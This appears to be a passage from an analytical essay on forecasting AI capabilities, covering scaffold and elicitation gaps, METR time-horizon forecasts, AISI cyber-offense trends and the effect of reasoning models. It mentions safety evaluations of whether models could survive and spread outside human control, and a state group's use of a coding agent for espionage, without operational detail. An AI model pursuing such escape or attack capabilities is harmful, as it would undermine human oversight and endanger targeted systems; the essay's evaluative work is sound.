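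In February 2026 a researcher at METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with METR's existing results for the same models in the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds respectively. To allow for chance, the researcher used the bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and repeats the calculation for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier, rougher checks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

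Some of the failures had to do with Claude Code and Codex being built for users who check on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once discovered at the last step of a four-step plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway; a human programmer checking the work would have sent it back.

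This is the best evidence for a small gap, because it uses the same tasks and measure as the trend. However, it covers only two models, and METR describes its versions of the two products as unpolished. The researcher thought small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, might bring moderate gains. A shortage of compute was a less likely explanation for the small gap, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might also have done better in that product, but the researcher doubted it would more than double the horizon. Even if the test missed a doubling, that would equal only three to six months of progress on the trend.

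*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. The paper analyses more than 30,000 agent runs and covers two large collections of benchmarks.

 

A safety test is often concerned with a few specific abilities, so a scaffold that merely exchanges some successes for others could still matter.

### Larger gaps on other tests

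Studies of other tasks have found much bigger effects. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues) used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in more than one scaffold and records accuracy and cost. The data covered 18 models and eight benchmarks, in areas such as software engineering, web browsing and scientific work. For each benchmark, the paper mostly compared a general-purpose scaffold with one designed for that benchmark.

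In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so this equalled roughly two years of progress in models. Gundlach and colleagues also compared how much of the variation in scores models and scaffolds explain. Adding the scaffolds to a regression on benchmark and price improved the fit more than adding the models did.

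In that last result, the share of variation that models explain depends on which models are on the leaderboard, and adding GPT-2 would raise it a great deal. The regression also holds price constant, which removes some of the advantage of larger and more expensive models. Gundlach and colleagues call their post a first pass. They had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis, and they warn that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

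*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports a contrasting result from Exgentic, a comparison of five models in five kinds of agent on six benchmarks, with no agent tailored to any benchmark. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in results than the choice of agent, though the agent still mattered. The two findings are compatible if much of what a scaffold adds comes from tailoring it to a particular task.

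Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled experiment. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of these questions to five models in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that writes a plan before carrying it out, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. GPT-5.5's scores on the same questions differed by only 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds.

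Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions but not on the harder ones. On the easier questions, the difference between the best and worst scaffold fell from 25 points for Haiku, the smallest model, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable. On the harder questions, it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

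The 28-point figure needs some caution. Starace excluded some runs that were spoiled by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting them as failures halves the gap for Opus to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser that the model had to operate itself instead of a search tool. The other two shared the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so the search tool may explain much of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, but most people would leave them on for hard questions.

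The most striking case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives scores for one model in two harnesses on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long.

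| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's best score rose from 62.7% in the first harness to 99.9% in the second, and reaching the higher score cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The model did far better in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the first at maximum effort.

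OpenAI had found the same problem two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model could finish commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record as it grew, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

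This large elicitation gap came from leaving out the two settings, which ChatGPT and Codex already used, rather than from a clever new technique found by an outsider. Ordinary users therefore had the fuller version of the model all along. ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness plain to compare companies fairly, and a test that copied the real product would have closed the gap. Still, OpenAI had to investigate to learn why its own model had done so badly, and it says low scores on public benchmarks had surprised it in the same way before.

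The change of model raised the score more than the change of harness did. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by another 37 points, to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

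### Why the results differ

A scaffold adds most when the one it replaces lacks something the task requires. Long games require memory, and the Standard harness removed much of it. GAIA questions require good web search. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems on a computer. A bare loop with a command line already gives an agent most of what it needs for these, so Claude Code had little to add. Epoch AI's observation that Claude Code makes the model inside it a far more capable programmer is true in comparison with a model that has no tools, but METR's ReAct agent already has tools.

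Scaffolds with the same name can differ in quality. METR's ReAct agent matched Claude Code in 2026, but in METR's 2024 experiment an open-source version of ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models on a set of customer-service tasks. GPT-4o completed 67% of them with a scaffold that calls tools directly and 40% with ReAct. That is a difference of only four tasks out of 15, but when a scaffold is compared with a weak baseline, the gap may mostly reflect the baseline's weakness.

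A benchmark gain that looks modest in percentage points could also be worth months of progress on the time-horizon trend. In METR's logistic formula, an improvement that raises the log-odds of success by Δ multiplies the time horizon by e^(Δ/β). The earlier example of a twelve-hour horizon used β = 0.6. With that value, a rise from 30% to 38%, the gain METR called small in 2024, would lengthen the horizon 1.8-fold. A rise from 56% to 84%, Starace's largest difference, would lengthen it more than tenfold. These figures are only illustrative, since neither study used METR's current tasks, and METR's direct comparison found no such increase.

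Cost is another source of disagreement. A hundredfold saving at equal accuracy, as in the strongest cases Gundlach and colleagues report, lets people make more attempts but does not by itself let a model do anything new. If an agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success. That matters if the user can recognise a success and failures have minor consequences. Real attempts are not independent, however. For example, GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the METR tasks near its horizon, and cheaper runs would not have helped with those.

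A scaffold that helps one model may hurt another. When Gundlach and colleagues switched scaffolds on GAIA, some models improved and others got worse, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order. A tester therefore cannot measure the gap once and apply the answer to the next model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap might still stay small for outsiders, because a company like Anthropic can train its models inside its own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders would find hard to match. They cannot tell from their data whether this is already happening.

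### Computing, systems and restricted assets

All of these studies are about software that a tester could in principle have tried. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue more broadly in *Position* that safety rules rely too heavily on testing models before release, because ability increasingly comes from "non-model gains". These are improvements that do not depend on a better base model.

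Inference gains come from using more computing power when the model runs. A method that combines many attempts at an answer let a small, 4-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Alibaba perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Anyone can download such a model, so this could make an ability available to people who have no access to the leading companies' products.

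Systems gains come from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. In late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for a cyber espionage campaign. Goemans and colleagues think that most products built on frontier models do not extend what AI can do, and that many once-new techniques are now so common that they no longer change the risk.

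Asset gains come from combining a model with something the company testing it does not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a private list of software flaws, so the company cannot measure them well. Goemans and colleagues say that these gains could be large, and cite Davidson and colleagues' finding that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is weaker support than it seems, because the gains of that size in the 2023 survey involved nothing secret. They came from fine-tuning on human instructions and from cleaned scientific text combined with a vote among many answers.

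Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what scaffolding and other elicitation can achieve. Most famous demonstrations of a powerful scaffold, including Big Sleep, used a model at or near the frontier. If the base model does set the limit, a tester who knows how good it is also knows roughly how far others can take it, as premise 2 requires. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if scaffolding doesn't raise the maximum capability, it makes weaker models more capable, so more people can reach dangerous results with cheaper or more widely available models.

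The reply is sensible, but it is also a large concession, because a rising floor is a worry about how fast abilities spread. Somebody watching the frontier would have seen those abilities earlier in a stronger model, so the reply is weaker evidence that the strongest models hold surprises. More usefully for that question, Goemans and colleagues suggest in the same paper that simple additions help less as models improve, while complex ones, such as teams of agents with many tools, may help more. Starace's results loosely fit this pattern, since Opus gained little from elaborate scaffolds on easy questions and a lot on hard ones. If the pattern is general, each generation of base model would allow larger gains from complex scaffolding.

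### Whether the gap has a trend

The closest thing to a measured trend comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2025. AISI tracked success rates over time on SWE-bench, a set of real software-engineering problems, for the strongest model in a simple ReAct agent and for the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the institute by then. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The newest models in the simple agent generally did not match the previous generation's best agent.

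AISI used the same kind of baseline as METR but got a very different result, probably in part because it compared the baseline with the best of many scaffolds. The builders of some of those scaffolds may have tuned them to this test. The resulting gap is larger than a typical user would see, though a determined attacker would also look for the best scaffold.

The two lines had begun to converge by the latest tests. AISI says it cannot tell whether this happened because scaffolds were becoming less useful, the best agents were running out of problems to solve, or scaffold builders had not yet adapted to the newest models. The skeptics would hope the first explanation is right.

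*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested an elaborate prompt on 100 problems. The prompt added 9 points to GPT-4o's score and nothing to GPT-5's. But GPT-5 already scored 97% without it, so no prompt could have added more than 3 points.

Others have looked for a trend and not found enough data. SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation, extended the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate how compute-equivalent gains grow over time. Its estimates were very rough, and it concluded that the question needs new experiments, including on how well different improvements combine. Gundlach and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how scaffolds have improved or how much further they could improve. Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the most promising to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between run-time compute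 and performance. They find systems gains harder to extrapolate, and they say even the present gap is difficult to establish for restricted assets.

METR's own data cannot fill this gap. Starace notes that for its original paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and much less on the others, and treated its results as reasonable lower bounds. Unequal elicitation effort may therefore explain some of the unevenness in the trend line. METR's repeated checks of commercial scaffolds are the start of a series and have so far shown no major gain. However, they cover only one kind of task and one kind of improvement.

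No one has measured a reliable trend in the elicitation gap. Premise 2 holds up reasonably well in a narrow form: on self-contained software tasks, a polished commercial product has added little to a model that METR had already tested in a competent simple agent. The measured gaps have been much larger on web research and long games, partly because the baseline scaffolds were poor. No study has established an upper limit on what others can add. Forecasters who use the time horizon trend for a released model and regulators who set a safety margin therefore have to assume a value for *g*.

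## How forecasts from these trends have fared

Premise 3 of the skeptics' reply is that the trend predicts how later models will perform, even when the methods of building them change. METR published its trend in March 2025 and has measured many newer models since, so the prediction can now be checked against those results.

### Fitting and forecasting

Fitting a curve to old results is easier than forecasting new ones, because the person fitting it already knows the results and can choose whichever starting date and shape suit them. A forecaster has to choose the growth rate, and say how large an error would count as a failure, before the new results arrive. Otherwise, people can call almost any result "on trend" afterwards.

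In March 2025, METR's data supported two different growth rates. The time horizon had doubled every 212 days across all models since 2019 (95% confidence interval 171 to 249 days), but every 104 days across models from 2024 alone. Both rates fit the newest models then available, but another year of growth would multiply the horizon by 3.3 at the first rate and by 11 at the second. The title of a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, states the general problem.

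The paper did include one test that was harder than fitting a trend to existing results. METR first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024, and only afterwards wrote the very short tasks it needed to test GPT-2 and GPT-3. The trend among the newer models, a doubling every 191 days, described the older ones well when METR extended it backwards. This is evidence of regularity, because METR found the trend before it measured the older models. But forecasting future models is riskier, because developers may invent new ways to train them.

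METR's published error range, which covered chance differences in tasks and runs, was also narrower than METR's real uncertainty. When METR projected the trend forward, it said that most of its uncertainty came from whether the results would carry over to real work and whether the rate would change, neither of which its error bars covered.

A change in the growth rate shifts a forecast far more than a wrong starting point does. METR gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is eight doublings away, which takes 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

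### Three later models

The simplest test starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and has a 60-minute horizon on METR's revised tasks. If the horizon doubles every 212 days, the predicted horizon after *d* days is 60 × 2^(*d*/212) minutes.

| Model | Days later | Predicted | Measured | Miss in doublings | Miss in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 103 min | 214 min | 1.1 | 7 months |
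| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 146 min | 320 min | 1.1 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 186 min | 719 min | 1.95 | 14 months |

Opus 4.6's measured horizon was nearly four times the predicted one, a miss of nearly two doublings. Two doublings take well over a year on this trend. A forecaster relying on the trend would have expected a twelve-hour horizon like Opus 4.6's in about March 2027, but Anthropic released the model in February 2026.

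Using the fast end of METR's confidence interval, a doubling time of 171 days, makes the forecast only slightly more accurate. It gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about four hours, a third of the measured figure. The forecast also starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had noted was already above the long-run trend line. Starting from the line itself would have produced larger errors.

Some of the forecast error comes from the measurements. The Opus 4.6 figure reflects METR's March 2026 correction, but the other two figures come from its January table. Correcting them could reduce the error for each by up to about two months.

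The revised tasks had a larger effect on GPT-5. On METR's original tasks, which the 2025 forecast was about, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 56 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. The trend predicts 96 minutes for GPT-5 on those tasks, so it missed by half a doubling, or less than four months. The prediction for Opus 4.5 was still off by more than seven months, at 137 minutes against a measured 289. Both predictions fell inside METR's wide confidence intervals for the two models on the original tasks, but neither did on the revised tasks.

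The Opus 4.6 result is the easiest to doubt, and the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* questions whether the model could really be a year ahead of the trend. But even the reduced figure of 5 hours 20 minutes, from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), is 0.8 doublings above the prediction, a miss of five and a half months. The uncertainties affect how far the long-run trend fell short, but none of these corrections makes its forecast too fast.

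### The faster rate METR also published

METR had noticed that growth might be speeding up. In its March 2025 announcement, it said there were reasons to think recent trends would predict the future better than older ones. Fitting only the 2024 and 2025 models moved the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier, but METR had much less confidence in this trend because it rested on six models. It had earlier found a doubling time of about three months for the 2024 models, and concluded that no extrapolation would be robust.

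Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) added o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, to a revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006). They still estimated the long-run doubling time at 207 days, and at 143 days for the models of 2024. In July, before GPT-5 came out, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described the trend as a doubling every seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

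Starting again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the two faster rates give these predictions:

| Model | 143-day doubling | 104-day doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 133 min | 179 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 225 min | 370 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 321 min | 602 min | 719 min |

The 104-day rate did well. It put the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 less than a month later than they arrived, and that of Opus 4.5 less than a month earlier. Extended to the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gives a horizon of about 41 hours. That is close to the working week reported in press accounts of METR's November update, although METR had changed its tasks by then. The 212-day rate gives about six hours for the same date.

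This is the best evidence for premise 3, but which rate to use is clear only in hindsight. With several rates published, one was likely to come close. METR led with the slower trend and warned readers against relying on the faster one. When Kwa and colleagues revised the paper, they replaced the 104-day doubling time with one of 143 days, which missed Opus 4.6 by five and a half months. The first version also reported a 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, though METR suspected that the time estimates for the benchmark's easiest tasks made growth look too fast. That rate would have predicted a time horizon of about 31 hours for Opus 4.6.

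METR's announcement also gave a looser range of one to four doublings a year, and most results have fallen within it. For Opus 4.6, the range was about two to fourteen hours, and the measured value was twelve. Opus 4.5 was also comfortably inside its range, while GPT-5, at 214 minutes, was slightly above its upper limit of 209. The forecast was successful, but the range is very wide, since after less than a year its top is seven times its bottom.

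In January 2026, METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by a main author of Kwa and colleagues' paper, estimated that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since that paper was published. At the long-run rate, they would have grown about two and a half times. Kwa and colleagues had forecast that agents would be able to do month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with 80% confidence. If agents did have a time horizon of a working week in September 2026, they need only two more doublings to reach a month, which would happen in late 2027 even at the long-run rate.

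### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast agents' scores on particular benchmarks. After testing six methods, they chose one that predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

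The first step fits a straight line, *z* = *cx* + *d*, to the best models' ratings over time, where *x* is the release date and *z* the rating. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score *y* between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped curve, *y* = σ(*ez* + *f*). The constants *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* are fitted to past models. Predicting through the rating lets a forecaster use the many models that have ratings, including those that nobody has run on the benchmark in question.

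To check the method, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing each model's Elo rating with a summary of its results on other benchmarks lowered the error slightly, to 8.2 points, but many frontier models lack those results. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the check provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

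They then made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation one assumes a simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation one follows the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

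Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 review of her own predictions, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, gives outcomes for two of these. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82%) on what appears to be Cybench, 16 points above the high forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had expected 90% in December 2026. Interpolating between their two figures puts 82% at about July 2026, roughly eight months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. On RE-Bench, Cotra notes that the best models already scored above 1, a level forecast for about December 2026.

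The eleven-month miss on RE-Bench is less damning than it sounds. The result fell near the early end of the forecast's 95% interval, which ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The forecast also used scores from models that METR had made little effort to elicit. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because elicitation was weak and nearly all their data came from models older than o1.

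Elicitation affected the forecast dates almost as much as the trend did. On SWE-bench Verified, agents were forecast to reach 90% in March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with a simple one. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast models would improve could still be wrong by nearly two years about when a particular agent would reach that score.

Forecasts based on judgement alone erred in the other direction. In December 2024 Cotra registered predictions for five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and she overestimated progress on nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. About a week after her prediction, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the best score from about 2% to about 24%. The benchmark was less than two months old, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate.

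### METR's six-month worst case

METR has also used the trend in a safety assessment. In November 2025 it published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends. METR wanted to know whether models that OpenAI might build over the following six months could automate AI research or survive and spread outside human control. Because those models did not exist yet, METR extrapolated from the trend.

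METR made the extrapolation deliberately aggressive. It resampled its data many times, and from each sample it estimated a growth rate for OpenAI's models and a horizon for the current model. It assumed OpenAI had reached that horizon 60 days earlier, since companies often run models internally before release. For each future date, METR took the value that only one projection in forty exceeded. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR believed most ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

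METR judged that a 20-hour horizon was still too short for either danger, partly because agents tend to do worse in real settings than on its tasks. It therefore rated the risk from further on-trend development as low. It also said it could not rule out a large break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It noted that it had been making projections for only about eight months.

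OpenAI's next measured flagship, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about six hours, well below the worst case. Opus 4.6 reached almost exactly twelve hours in February 2026. METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April, is 16 hours, about a fifth above the worst case.

The comparison is not quite fair, because METR's forecast covered only OpenAI's models and Anthropic built Mythos. The forecast may have held for its stated purpose. But anyone who used it as a worst case for the whole industry would have been wrong within six months, and by an unknown amount. METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have shown whether a model had passed the 20-hour limit the argument relied on.

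A horizon above 20 hours would not have proved the low-risk finding wrong either, because METR's argument also depended on how agents perform outside tests. The extrapolation worked best as a reason not to expect danger soon, when combined with other evidence and an early date for checking again.

### Cyberattack skills

AISI has tracked a similar trend in cybersecurity, where the hazard is more direct. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, in self-contained exercises such as reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, focuses on the 80% time horizon. Just over a third of the task lengths come from experts' timed attempts, and the rest are estimates.

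In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026, it estimated the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. For a government waiting for an ability three doublings away, the revision shortens the expected wait from 24 months to 14. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

Before those two models, the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months had looked stable. When AISI left out each earlier model in turn, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The fit therefore didn't depend on any single earlier result, but this check couldn't show whether the next model would follow the trend.

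AISI had too few long tasks to show clearly how far above the trend the two models were, and METR had a similar problem. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit on how much computing the model could use.

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach eight hours in roughly August 2027. If the six long tasks are typical of their length, Mythos Preview reached that level more than a year early. But six tasks are a small sample, and people had timed few attempts at them.

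AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable between models. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its larger exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that performance would keep rising beyond that, especially for recent models. The trend line therefore understates what an attacker who can pay for more tokens could get from the same model, and probably understates it more for newer models than for older ones.

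AISI was surprised again when Anthropic gave it a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version of the same model, which did better than the one it had first tested. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These results show that a forecast tied to release dates can miss a change between two versions of one model. The simulated networks were small and had no active defences, so success on them doesn't establish that the model could break into a well-defended company.

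AISI says that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and that it cannot tell whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Treating the 4.7-month figure as a failed AISI forecast would therefore be unfair. But the skeptics' reply is sound only if such figures work as predictions.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

Cotra's careful forecast for 2026 quickly came to look out of date. On 14 January, when Opus 4.5 held the record at just under five hours, she predicted that the longest measured 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and the same chance to more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she guessed a little higher because growth might have sped up.

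A few weeks later METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, said her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take METR's exact figure literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that agents had built a web browser and other large, precisely specified programs. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

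That guess was in line with the recent rate, since going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling about every 108 days. If the working-week figure in the press accounts of November is right, the best models were then at about 40 hours, which is at the top of her January range and well below her revised guess. Neither forecast can be judged conclusively, because the year was not over and METR had changed its tasks. But her first forecast probably underestimated progress, and her revised guess may have been too high.

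Cotra also gave a reason why the horizon might grow faster than exponentially. One person usually has to do a one-hour debugging job alone, but a team can divide up a project of several months. If agents can complete 80-hour tasks and manage each other's work, they might be able to make progress on much longer projects without becoming more skilled. Their measured horizons would then rise faster than any past trend implies. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

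The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published three months after the previous forecast, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change was partly due to new models and partly due to a change in measurement, the switch to METR's revised tasks.

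*METR Time Horizons*, a post that put recent growth at about tenfold a year, predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The November accounts give almost exactly the same rate, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the forecast covered another year.

### Errors of months

This record gives considerable support to skeptics of the worry about capability surprise. Every forecast from a trend got the direction right, and most missed by months. Someone who took METR's seven-month trend seriously in March 2025 would have expected agents that could do several hours' work, and would have been much better prepared than someone who ignored it. Forecasts from the faster rate were more accurate still, and METR had published that rate before any of the three later models existed.

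People who worry about surprise can reply that the forecasts mostly erred by predicting progress that was too slow. GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all performed above the long-run METR trend. Pimpale and colleagues predicted too little progress on both benchmarks with a known outcome, and AISI's first and second estimates were also too slow. The argument from surprise is about this kind of error, because it leaves a regulator with less time than planned.

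These misses concern a handful of models released within about nine months, and all of them may reflect one acceleration that older data could not fully capture, so they don't amount to seven separate failures. They are good evidence that growth rates can change faster than forecasters adjust, but weaker evidence that forecasts from trends are always too low, and Cotra's overestimates for 2025 show that forecasters can also err in the other direction.

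The cyber results are harder for the skeptics to dismiss. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time for software tasks only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0, but the same model was far above the trend on AISI's own cyber tasks. METR's figure for Mythos is only a lower bound, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks. Still, a regulator watching only the general software trend would have had little warning of the jump in cyber skills. Neither set had tasks long enough to measure the size of this forecasting miss, so it is impossible to say whether it was the largest.

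An error of months matters more for short-term plans than for long-term ones. Eight months makes little difference to a decision about where to build a research institute. But METR's safety assessment covered the next six months, and the long-run trend was wrong by more than that for all three models on the revised tasks. The 104-day rate would have been accurate enough, but in early 2025 a planner would have needed a reason to trust a trend based on six models over one based on six years of data.

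## Whether reasoning models broke the trend

The forecasts of 2025 were wrong mostly because progress sped up, and the most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, when it also announced results for a successor, o3. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by pre-training larger ones. The months around o1 are therefore the best test so far of premise 3, which requires a trend to survive a change in how developers build models.

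### One event on several measures

Mathematics scores rose abruptly. On one benchmark, o1 nearly doubled GPT-4o's score, and the early version of o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from about 2% to about 24%. It also did far better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

o1, the first full reasoning model, was only two or three months ahead of METR's time-horizon trend, which METR had fitted mostly to non-reasoning models. On METR's original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and o1, thirteen months later, had one of 39 minutes. At METR's long-run rate at the time, a doubling every 212 days, the horizon would have reached about 31 minutes.

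The Epoch Capabilities Index supports a view between these two. Benchmarks usually stop being useful after one to three years, because the best models come close to full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the following scores for some models that set a record on release.

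| Model | Released | Index | Confidence interval | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | no |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | 116.7–129.5 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | 125.2–134.0 | no |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 129.7–139.7 | yes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.9–143.8 | yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 | yes |
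| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 | yes |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an increase of roughly 90%. The same analysis finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024. The index has continued to rise at about the faster rate. In September 2026 Epoch AI put growth over the previous two years at 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 that month implies about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

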